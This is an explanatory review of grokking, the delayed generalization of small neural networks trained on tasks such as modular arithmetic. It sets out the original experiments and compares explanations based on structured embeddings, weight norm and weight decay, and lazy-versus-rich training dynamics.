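# Explaining grokking through weight norm and circuit efficiency

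## What grokking is and what a theory of it must explain

Grokking is generalization, meaning success on unseen examples, that comes long after a neural network has fitted its training data. Early in training, the network answers nearly all of its training examples correctly but does little better than guessing on unseen ones. Training continues with no visible improvement, often for tens or even hundreds of times as long as that first stage took. Then accuracy on the unseen examples climbs, in many cases to almost 100 percent.

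Engineers tend to stop training a network once it has overfitted, meaning that it fits its training examples but fails on others, because more training rarely helps. Grokking was discovered partly because one run wasn't stopped. Alethea Power, who led the OpenAI team that first reported it, told a conference in September 2022 that a colleague had gone on vacation and left the run going, a story that Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) retells. The team took the name from the science-fiction writer Robert A. Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed.

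### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to fill in the blanks of operation tables. Such a table lists the result of an operation like addition or division for every pair of inputs. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4. The network could learn about 5 only from equations containing 5. The researchers trained the network on a random share of each table and tested it on the rest.

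Their best-known run used division modulo 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table's 9,312 entries. The transformer had about 400,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each training step changed them slightly. It answered nearly all the training equations correctly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there approached 100 percent only near step one million.

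Power and colleagues made that run an extreme case to show how late generalization can begin. They switched off weight decay, which pushes the weights toward zero during training. They left it on in most of their other experiments, where it helped more than anything else they tried, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives.

The delay before generalization also depended on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent, so removing five points would multiply it by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together and the delay shrank. On a few tables, the networks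 never generalized within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized the training entries but failed to generalize even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

### The basic terms, on one example

Most later work uses modular addition, which means adding a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the task is popular because its table of answers is finite, so a flexible network can memorize any sample of it, yet one short rule covers every entry.

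With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. For instance, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of these sums, about 3,830 of them. Training accuracy is the share of those 3,830 that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right of the remaining 8,900 or so. Random guessing would get less than 1 percent right on either set.

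The network represents each of the 113 input numbers by an embedding, a learned vector that here has 128 entries and starts out random. From the two embeddings it computes 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is its answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples:

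loss = average of −log( exp(logit of correct answer) / sum of exp(all logits) )

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which can keep falling after training accuracy has reached 100 percent. Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the 112 others by a margin m. The loss is then log(1 + 112e⁻ᵐ), which is about 0.005 for a margin of 10 and about 0.0000002 for a margin of 20. A network that already gets every training sum right can therefore still lower its loss by producing larger logits, and larger weights are a simple way to produce them.

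Weight decay pushes the other way. The weight norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and weight decay of strength γ adds a penalty on it, so that training minimizes

loss + (γ/2)‖θ‖²

Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both used the optimizer AdamW for their main experiments. AdamW shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. At their settings (γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001), this removes a thousandth of every weight at each step, so weights decay toward zero unless gradients from the loss keep restoring them.

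The last term is the initialization scale α, the factor by which a researcher multiplies the usual random starting weights. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports a single run of a two-layer network with p = 17 and α = 5. The network fitted its 158 training sums after about 400 steps but needed about 10,500 to reach 90 percent test accuracy, some 26 times as long. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as this ratio, the time to generalize divided by the time to fit. In the original division run, the ratio was on the order of 1,000.

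### What a grokked network computes

A circuit is an internal mechanism of a network that turns inputs into logits. A memorizing circuit gets only the training examples right, while a generalizing circuit also gets unseen examples right. Nanda and colleagues showed that a generalizing circuit for modular addition actually exists by working out from the weights of a grokked transformer how it adds.

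Adding a and b modulo 113 is like turning a dial with 113 marks by a marks and then by b more. A full turn leads back to the start, so the dial gives the remainder automatically. The network uses several such dials, each turning at its own rate ω = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the dial's frequency. The computation has three stages.

1. The embedding converts a and b into rotations, which it stores as cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
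2. The middle layers compose the two rotations. They multiply these values and combine the products according to the school identities cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer turns the dial back by c, which yields cos(ω(a+b−c)), and adds up the results over all frequencies.

The logit for c is therefore a weighted sum of terms cos(ω(a+b−c)). Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because whatever the frequency, some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The transformer used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose terms all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five carry equal weight, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

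The evidence for this reading is unusually direct. A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. The other components of the logits were therefore slightly harmful.

A team at MIT found other networks that add using the same circular embeddings but a different algorithm, which the team named "pizza" to distinguish it from the rotation algorithm, or "clock". According to Quanta Magazine, variants of the two made up about 40 percent of the algorithms that the team's networks learned, and the team could not decipher the rest. The rotation circuit is thus a well-documented example of a generalizing circuit, but not every grokked network need contain it.

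### Gradual growth behind a sudden jump

Once they knew which five frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could go back through its training and look for them. They defined two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits and so tracks how well the rotation circuit performs alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and scores what is left on the training examples, which shows how far the network still relies on memorization. The two measures divide the run into three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this experiment is also one step.)

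| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted and excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Restricted stays high, excluded falls | — |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both flat | Restricted starts to fall, excluded rises | Falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Restricted keeps falling, excluded levels off | Falls sharply |

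For 8,000 epochs, the accuracy curves did not reveal that the network was changing how it answered the training sums. The circuit was in place well before test accuracy jumped. Test accuracy rose during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorizing components that had been interfering with the answers on unseen sums.

Both measures are hard to use for predicting such a jump because they depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network. The researchers also say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come.

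### Grokking as a mystery and a warning

Grokking has been presented to the public both as a puzzle and as a reason for concern about AI. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) opens with the OpenAI experiment, and in it Lauro Langosco, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that there is any consensus on the cause. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, published in January 2022, the same month as the OpenAI paper, Steinhardt (2022) cited grokking alongside abilities that had appeared as language models grew, and argued that AI systems will keep developing behavior that past trends do not predict. The Center for AI Policy's *Overview of Emergent and Novel Behavior in AI Systems* (2024) put grokking on a similar list and advised policymakers to assume that more advanced systems will have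 new and dangerous abilities. Grokking differs greatly from the jumps these warnings concern. It happens over training time, in one small network with a fixed set of examples, whereas the feared jumps come from larger networks with more data and computing power. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do. How much we can learn about larger networks from grokking depends on what causes the delay.

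### Three questions for a theory

A theory of grokking must explain why the network leaves a solution that already fits the training data. At 100 percent training accuracy the loss is close to zero, so one would expect the weights to settle. Weight decay is the obvious candidate explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks took much longer to grok when weight decay was weak, and did not grok at all without it or some other form of regularization, the general name for pressures toward simpler solutions. But in the division run of Power and colleagues, the network generalized without weight decay, though very late. Training on small random batches adds noise to each step, and since they found that such noise helps generalization, it may have contributed in that run. Anyone who explains grokking by weight decay has to account for that run or accept that grokking has more than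 one cause.

A theory of grokking must explain why generalization takes so long. The time a model takes to fit its training data is a poor predictor of the delay that follows. Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, and all of them memorized their training data within 250 steps. Those that grokked reached 95 percent test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. A satisfactory theory would explain how the delay depends on quantities that a researcher can set, such as γ, α and the number of training examples, and would roughly predict its length.

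A theory of grokking should explain why too little data prevents generalization. In the permutation results, the delay before generalization grows steeply as the training set shrinks. A network that has not generalized when training stops might have done so later, or might never have done so because memorization is the better solution for a training set that small. Both cases look the same on a chart of test accuracy, and a theory should let us tell them apart. It should also explain why the delay disappears when there is plenty of data.

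Three theories address these questions. One starts from the structure of the embeddings. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) focuses on the weight norm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits.

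## How structured embeddings produce generalization

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that a network generalizes when its embeddings come to reflect the structure of the task, and that generalization is delayed when the embeddings change more slowly than the rest of the network. They used an effective theory, a method from physics that describes a complicated system by a few simple quantities. Their theory describes how the embeddings move and leaves out almost everything else.

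### A network that adds embeddings

The theory concerns a deliberately simple network that learns ordinary addition, without remainders. It has an embedding Eₖ for each number k from 0 to p − 1. To compute i + j, it adds the two vectors and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that turns the vector into an answer:

answer = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ)

Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not, and that the decoder has learned to answer 14 when it receives E₆ + E₈. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives a vector that it already labels 14, so it gets 5 + 9 right. With random embeddings the two vectors would differ, and training would not have taught the decoder what to answer for E₅ + E₉.

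The equation means that the step from E₆ to E₅ equals the step from E₉ to E₈, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues count i, j, m and n as a parallelogram when Eᵢ + Eⱼ and Eₘ + Eₙ differ by no more than a small tolerance. A parallelogram is correct if i + j = m + n, and their representation quality index is the share of all possible correct parallelograms that the embeddings contain. For p = 4 there are three: E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂ and E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂. Embeddings that satisfy only one of these equations have an index of 1/3. Evenly spaced points on a line have an index of 1, and random embeddings almost always have an index of 0.

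To check that parallelograms account for generalization, Liu and colleagues calculated how many sums a network could get right from its training examples and parallelograms alone. For p = 10 and one-dimensional embeddings, the calculation agreed well with the accuracy they measured. They warn that the index is too strict in higher dimensions. If embeddings lined up perfectly in one dimension but were arbitrary in all the others, the index would be near 0, but the network would still generalize if the decoder didn't use the arbitrary dimensions.

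### Why enough examples force the embeddings onto a line

Training creates parallelograms, assuming the network fits its training set perfectly and the decoder never gives the same output for two different vectors. If 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set, the decoder must output 14 for both, which it can do only if E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉. Any two training sums with the same total impose an equation like this on the embeddings.

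A small case shows how these equations combine. With p = 6 there are 21 different sums, counting i + j and j + i as one. Take a training set of seven: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3. They impose

- E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ (total 2)
- E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃ (total 4)
- E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃ (total 6)

Put E₀ at position 0 and E₁ at position 1. The first equation places E₂ at 2. The second makes E₄ equal to E₃ + 1, and since E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃, E₃ must be 3 and E₄ must be 4. That leaves E₅ at 5. The embeddings now lie on a line in the right order, evenly spaced, and the decoder can answer any sum whose total it has met in training, such as 2 + 2. (Liu and colleagues count eight sums in this example because they list 2 + 4 twice.)

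Shifting or stretching the whole line breaks none of the equations, so two positions always remain free, and fixing the rest takes p − 2 independent equations, or eight for p = 10. A total that occurs k times in the training set supplies k − 1 equations. A random 22 of the 55 sums cover about 14 of the 19 possible totals on average, so they supply about 22 − 14 = 8 equations. This count is rough because some equations may follow from others, but it agrees with the calculation by Liu and colleagues, who found that the probability of a training set forcing the embeddings onto a line rises steeply at about 40 percent of the data, or 22 sums. In training runs, the number of steps needed to push the index above 0.95 also changed abruptly at about 40 percent.

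### How long the embeddings take

To predict the time as well, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's real loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ = (average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²) / (sum of all |Eₖ|²)

The average runs over pairs of training sums with the same total. Minimizing the loss pulls the two sums in each pair toward the same point in embedding space, and the loss is zero once every pair coincides. Because of the division, shrinking the embeddings toward zero does not by itself lower the loss.

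Under this loss, the embeddings R change at the rate dR/dt = −HR, where H is a matrix that depends on which sums are in the training set. One can split any arrangement of embeddings into independent patterns, each of which decays as exp(−λt) with its own eigenvalue λ of H. The two lowest eigenvalues are zero and correspond to shifting and stretching the line. The third, λ₃, belongs to the slowest pattern that has to disappear. It falls to 1/e of its size, about 37 percent, in a time of 1/λ₃. Each training step advances time by the learning rate η, so this takes

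1/(λ₃η) steps

With η = 0.001 and λ₃ = 0.2, this period lasts 5,000 steps. After three periods, only 5 percent of the pattern remains, and Liu and colleagues found that about three periods brought the embeddings onto the line, both in the theory and in a trained network. To compare the prediction with many training runs, they plotted 1/(2λ₃η) instead, which would give 2,500 steps here. The factor of two matters little because the match is only qualitative. Runs with a larger λ₃ did finish sooner, but not after the predicted number of steps. They suggest that the theory's lack of a decoder explains the difference.

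The same eigenvalue explains the data threshold. When the training set supplies too few equations, a third pattern can persist without raising the loss, so λ₃ is zero and the predicted time to generalize is infinite. Just above the threshold, λ₃ is usually small and generalization is slow. Adding data raises λ₃ and shortens the time needed, which fits the steep rise in training time that Power and colleagues saw as they removed data. Within the toy model, λ₃ can be computed from the training set before training begins, so it can be used to predict whether a network needs more time or will never generalize.

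### A race between embeddings and decoder

Grokking requires the network to fit its training set early, long before its embeddings become structured. A sufficiently flexible decoder can fit the training set even with random embeddings, by learning a separate answer for each vector it receives. The loss then falls close to zero, and so do the gradients that would reorganize the embeddings.

Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate, its weight decay γ and the embeddings' learning rate. For addition with p = 10, they trained on 45 of the 55 sums, far above the threshold, so a lack of data could not explain the failures. They sorted the runs into four phases according to what happened within 100,000 steps.

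| Phase | Above 90% on training set | Above 90% on test set | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later | Embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, at least 1,000 steps later | Between comprehension and memorization |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Fast decoder with little weight decay, or slow embeddings |
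| Confusion | No | No | Fast decoder with strong weight decay |

On this view grokking is a near miss, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it results from poorly tuned settings.

Their effective loss cannot predict these phases, because it contains no decoder. Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, put the decoder back for a simpler task, in which a network judges whether a relation holds between two items, for example whether they belong to the same group. Let r be half the distance between the embeddings of two items in one group, and let A measure how strongly the decoder's output responds to that distance. With learning rates η_E for the embeddings and η_D for the decoder, the two change as

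dr/dt = −η_E A² r  and  dA/dt = −2η_D A r²

The embeddings are pulled together as if by a spring of strength A², which weakens as the decoder learns to ignore the distance r between them. The quantity A²/(2η_D) − r²/η_E stays constant. If it is positive, r reaches zero first, so the embeddings merge and the network generalizes. If it is negative, A reaches zero while the embeddings are still apart, and the network has memorized. When A and r both start at 1, the embedding learning rate η_E must be more than twice the decoder learning rate η_D for the network to generalize. In experiments on three relations, the boundary between generalization and memorization followed a fixed ratio of the two learning rates, as the equations predict.

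Liu and colleagues also tested their ideas on a transformer that learned addition modulo 53. In one run, it reached 100 percent training accuracy and 10 percent test accuracy after 1,000 steps, and 100 percent test accuracy by step 20,000. A two-dimensional projection of the embeddings showed no structure at step 1,000 and a circle at step 20,000. Applying weight decay to the decoder alone made the transformer generalize much sooner. At high rates, dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy. Both results fit the idea that restraining the decoder makes the network rely more on its embeddings, but they are weak evidence for it because weight decay and dropout discourage overfitting in general, and weight decay had not brought the same benefit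 in the toy model.

*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) tests this more directly by varying the embeddings themselves. It compares networks that learn addition modulo 113 from different representations of the numbers. Networks grokked when each number was an arbitrary symbol or a vector from one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. They generalized steadily, without the long delay, when the numbers were in binary or encoded as sines and cosines like those Nanda and colleagues found in a grokked transformer. Binary did not help with modular multiplication, so the structure has to suit the task.

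### How far the theory reaches

The toy model has addition built into it, whereas a transformer must learn how to combine its two inputs. Baek and colleagues found that their networks needed less data when the decoder received the difference between two embeddings, which suited the task, than when it received the embeddings side by side and had to learn how to compare them. The 40 percent threshold therefore applies to a network with addition built in, and to one small table.

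Modular addition, the usual test bed, also fits the parallelogram account poorly. If the embeddings lie on a circle, the sum of two of them points along a line whose direction depends on a + b, but its length depends on a − b. Two pairs with the same answer then give different vectors, so they do not form a parallelogram. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring distance by how the decoder treats the vectors, so that all points in one "pizza slice" count as close together, but they did not work out the theory for that case. When they extended parallelograms to permutations of three objects, the networks got more answers right than the parallelograms implied, which led them to conclude that some other mechanism must also produce generalization.

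Varma and colleagues object that the theory covers a non-modular task with an "inexpressive architecture", and that it does not explain semi-grokking, in which delayed generalization reaches only partial test accuracy. The toy model can produce partial accuracy: in one run with p = 11, embeddings with an index of 0.6 gave 90 percent test accuracy. But the effective loss includes no memorizing solution that could keep accuracy low once the data determine the full structure. The theory also cannot explain ungrokking. Evenly spaced embeddings have zero effective loss on any training set, so removing examples would not change their spacing.

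*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) also describes two learning speeds, but it treats everything before the final layer as the representation and only the final layer, the readout, as the part that turns the representation into logits. The team trained several networks on modular addition, permutations and a parity task, and tracked how easily a simple classifier could separate inputs with different answers. Roughly 20 to 80 percent of the improvement in separability on training inputs, and 5 to 50 percent on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. During that time the readout was learning in a direction that favored the training examples. This bias faded as the network generalized and was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. The gradual improvement in separability fits the effective theory, in which embeddings approach the line from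 the first step. Chou and colleagues' account doesn't require built-in addition or parallelograms, but their measurements provide no quantity like λ₃ that would predict the threshold or the delay.

Good structure may also continue to develop after generalization. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. In simple networks trained on arithmetic modulo 59, the rank at the moment of generalization was typically three to five times its final value, and it took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. In a transformer, the ratio was only 1.3 to 1.5. Liu and colleagues had seen the dimension of their transformer's embeddings fall sharply after generalization, and took this to fit the idea that a network generalizes when it discovers a low-dimensional structure. Truong's results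 complicate that interpretation, because at least some of the compression seems to be a consequence of generalization or a separate process. The order also varies with the network's design. In a small set of runs, 87 percent of the compression preceded generalization in one transformer, but only 25 percent did when the transformer included layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals.

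The effective theory also assumes a pull on the embeddings but doesn't explain what keeps them moving once the training loss is close to zero. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) attributes the movement to a falling weight norm. In its simulation of modular addition, the training loss was exactly zero throughout, yet the network began to generalize after about 1,000 steps and its embeddings formed circles.

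## How weight norm sets the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues argued that a network groks when it starts with weights too large for good generalization. The network fits its training examples almost at once, but weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights to a suitable size. Unlike the effective theory of embeddings, this account does not require knowing the structure of the task, so the team could test it on images, text and molecules. The account also gives a formula for the delay.

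### L-shaped training loss, U-shaped test loss

Liu and colleagues first measured how well a network can do at each weight norm. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step so that only their direction could change, and plotted the final training and test losses against the norm. Training loss was high at small norms, then fell to near zero and stayed there at larger norms, forming an L. Test loss formed a U, with its lowest point near a norm they call w_c. They named the mismatch between the two curves the "LU mechanism".

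When its weight norm is above w_c, a network can fit the training examples and still fail on others. A network that starts there quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits only the training examples. The training loss is then almost zero, so its gradient is too, and only weight decay still moves the weights. Weight decay slowly shrinks them until the norm reaches w_c and the network generalizes. A network that starts below w_c generalizes early because it never passes through the region of large weights.

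### The delay formula

Once the training loss is negligible, weight decay shrinks the norm w at the rate dw/dt = −γw. Starting from w₀, the norm after time t is

w(t) = w₀e^(−γt)

and it reaches w_c when t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Each training step advances time by the learning rate η, so the delay is

steps ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

Suppose a network starts at twice the good norm w_c and η = 0.0003. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the delay is about 2,300 steps at γ = 1 and 77,000 steps at γ = 0.03. The starting norm matters less than γ because it enters through a logarithm. Starting at four times w_c instead of twice only doubles the delay.

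Liu and colleagues used this learning rate in a teacher–student experiment, in which one small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another with different random weights. The student had 100 training examples, and its test loss was lowest near α = 1, the usual initialization scale. Students that started at α = 0.5 generalized quickly at every γ. Those that started at α = 2 failed to generalize without weight decay, grokked at γ = 0.03 and generalized faster at γ = 1. In a finer sweep from γ = 0.03 to γ = 1, the time to fit the training set did not depend on γ, and the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. The time to generalize was also inversely proportional to γ for a transformer trained on modular addition, across roughly two orders of magnitude in γ.

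### Grokking on images, text and molecules

If large starting weights cause grokking, enlarging them should produce it on tasks where it does not normally occur. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after multiplying its initial weights by a constant, α. The network fitted the images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. At α = 9, this delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay strength, γ, for values between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger weight decay disrupted training. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than this relationship predicts, perhaps because training itself also favors simpler solutions.

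The effect was weaker on 1,000 IMDb film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. At α = 6 and γ = 1, the network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000, without a sharp jump. On QM9, a database of small molecules, the network predicted how easily an electric field distorts each molecule. With 200 training molecules and α = 3, test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. Neither task produced grokking at α = 1. With larger training sets, the training and test curves had similar shapes, so there was no mismatch to cause a delay.

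The formula does not easily account for the QM9 result. Liu and colleagues used no weight decay in that experiment, so the predicted delay is infinite. They infer that some implicit regularization took the place of weight decay, but they do not identify it.

### Why arithmetic groks at ordinary initialization

A network can grok modular addition without having its initial weights enlarged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, because poor embeddings require a larger weight norm than good ones. For example, in ordinary addition of the numbers from 0 to 99, the decoder has to distinguish only 199 possible totals if the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line. If they are random, it may have to learn separate answers for up to 5,050 sums, which takes larger weights. A starting norm that suits the random embeddings at the beginning of training is therefore too large for the orderly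 ones that generalize.

This also explains what keeps the embeddings moving, which the effective theory leaves open. Liu and colleagues mapped the training loss of the toy addition network against two quantities, the decoder's weight norm and the messiness of the embeddings, which runs from 0 (evenly spaced) to 1 (random). At large norms the loss is near zero however messy the embeddings are, so weight decay shrinks the decoder and the embeddings stay where they are. Eventually the decoder is barely large enough to fit the training set with such messy embeddings. The loss starts to rise, and its gradient pushes toward larger weights and tidier embeddings. Weight decay cancels the push toward larger weights, and the network drifts along the edge of the low-loss region toward tidier embeddings. If the embeddings and decoder have the same learning rate, the whole journey takes

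(L + h tan θ) / (ηγ) steps

Here L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the distance in messiness, and θ is the angle between the edge and the norm axis. Without the second term, this reduces to the simple formula. More training data makes θ smaller, which shortens the delay. The edge led to the generalizing solution with 45 or 55 training examples but not with 25 or 35, so with the smaller sets the network would not generalize however long it trained.

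On MNIST, neither loss depended much on messiness. Raw images of digits are already a fairly good representation, so a network can do well on them without learning a better one.

The explanation suggests that constraining the weight norm could remove grokking. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, the norm rose while the network overfitted, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When they instead held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

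### A proof of the formula, and a different reason for it

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved a very similar result. For a network with a large initialization scale α and small but nonzero weight decay, they showed that a sharp transition occurs near

t = ln(α)/γ

This is the *Omnigrok* formula with α in place of w₀/w_c. The proof covers smooth networks that output zero at the start of training and are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The transition is sharp in the sense that, as α grows, its duration becomes negligible compared with the wait before it.

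In one experiment, a model had to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5 percent of its entries. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0001, the formula predicts about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and its error on the others dropped after about a million, roughly four times the prediction.

Lyu and colleagues object to the good-norm explanation. A homogeneous network can represent exactly the same classifiers at every norm, since rescaling the weights changes the size of its outputs but not their order. A large norm therefore cannot by itself rule out a generalizing solution, but it does change how training proceeds. In a two-layer homogeneous network with α = 100, the scaling magnifies outputs 10,000 times, so a tiny change in the weights' direction is enough to fit the training set. The features the network computes from its inputs remain almost as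 random as they were at initialization. Weight decay then shrinks the weights without changing their direction much, until the magnification is gone. From that point the network can fit the data only by changing its features, and it moves toward solutions that fit the training set with the smallest possible norm.

Whether a low weight norm helps generalization depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the solution the network learns early generalizes better than the one it learns later. The network first reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test examples, but with much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, no better than guessing. They call this "misgrokking".

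### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking that a falling weight norm cannot explain. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. The same happened when a network learned a quadratic function of its inputs.

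They explain both cases by a change in how the network learns. In "lazy" training, it keeps the features it started with and only adjusts how it combines them, much as in the early phase Lyu and colleagues describe. In "rich" training, it learns new features. Grokking occurs when the initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to learn better features but not so much that training and test loss fall together. Large initial weights make a network lazy, and so does multiplying its outputs by a large constant.

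To separate laziness from weight norm, Kumar and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok*, keeping the enlarged initial weights and varying only the output multiplier. With a small enough multiplier, the grokking disappeared. They could also remove or strengthen grokking in the teacher–student experiment without changing the initial norm. So a large initial norm was not enough to cause grokking in these two experiments.

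Weight decay still has a role in Kumar and colleagues' account, because it forces the features to change and so ends lazy training sooner. In a transformer on modular addition, raising γ from 1 to 5 eliminated the delay, and a larger output multiplier brought it back. But they give no formula for the time to generalize. They also found that this transformer left the lazy regime early and grokked anyway, so they consider the transition from lazy to rich training sufficient but not necessary for grokking.

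Others have found similar exceptions. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay while the norm kept rising. According to Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Golechha found the same on MNIST and IMDb in 2024 and concluded that weight norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes a fast lazy phase followed by slow norm reduction. It states that, as far as is known, grokking requires weight decay in regression, where a network predicts quantities instead of categories. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic function is a counterexample.

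Pressures other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute weights, which favors few nonzero weights, or the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank weight matrices. Networks trained with either penalty grokked addition modulo 97, and weaker penalties led to longer delays. With the first penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalized. The researchers also proved that under certain conditions the delay is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of whatever penalty favors the generalizing solution. The inverse dependence on γ in *Omnigrok* is therefore weak evidence that the weight norm in particular matters, because any weak pressure that dominates once the training loss is small would produce the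 same dependence.

The penalty has to suit the problem. In one experiment, Notsawo and colleagues tried to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a penalty on absolute values, they recovered the numbers after a delay. With weight decay alone, the error changed abruptly, but they never recovered the numbers.

### What happens when the norm cannot fall

In ordinary training, many other things change as the norm falls, so a network that generalizes at a certain norm may not do so because of that norm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found evidence that networks generalize at a consistent norm, but also evidence that the norm is not the cause. They varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay on addition modulo 97, and found that weight decay mattered most. In one type of network, raising weight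 decay (γ) tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to 25,000, close to the predicted factor of ten. At γ = 0.002, the network could no longer fit its training set.

Five networks of the same width, including two transformers, grokked when their typical weight had shrunk to a similar size, between 0.016 and 0.025. But the time this took varied far more than the formula predicts. Two of the networks differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear function applied inside each layer. They had the same γ and η and almost the same starting and final norms, so the formula predicts nearly equal delays, but one took 54,000 steps and the other 180,000. For one of the transformers, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights that much in about 1,600 steps, yet the delay was 58,000. Gradients from the loss must have counteracted the decay for much of that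 time. Manir and Rupa ran each of these networks only once, but the gaps are large.

Truong and colleagues tested whether the norm itself matters by holding it fixed. They first trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 without constraining the norm. These networks grokked at a norm of about 55, whether they trained on 30 or 65 percent of the sums. The researchers then repeated the training, but after each network had memorized its training set, they rescaled all its weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. Networks held above 55 still grokked, so generalization did not require the norm to fall to 55. Every network grokked at the first three norms below, and most did at the highest before training stopped at 30,000 steps.

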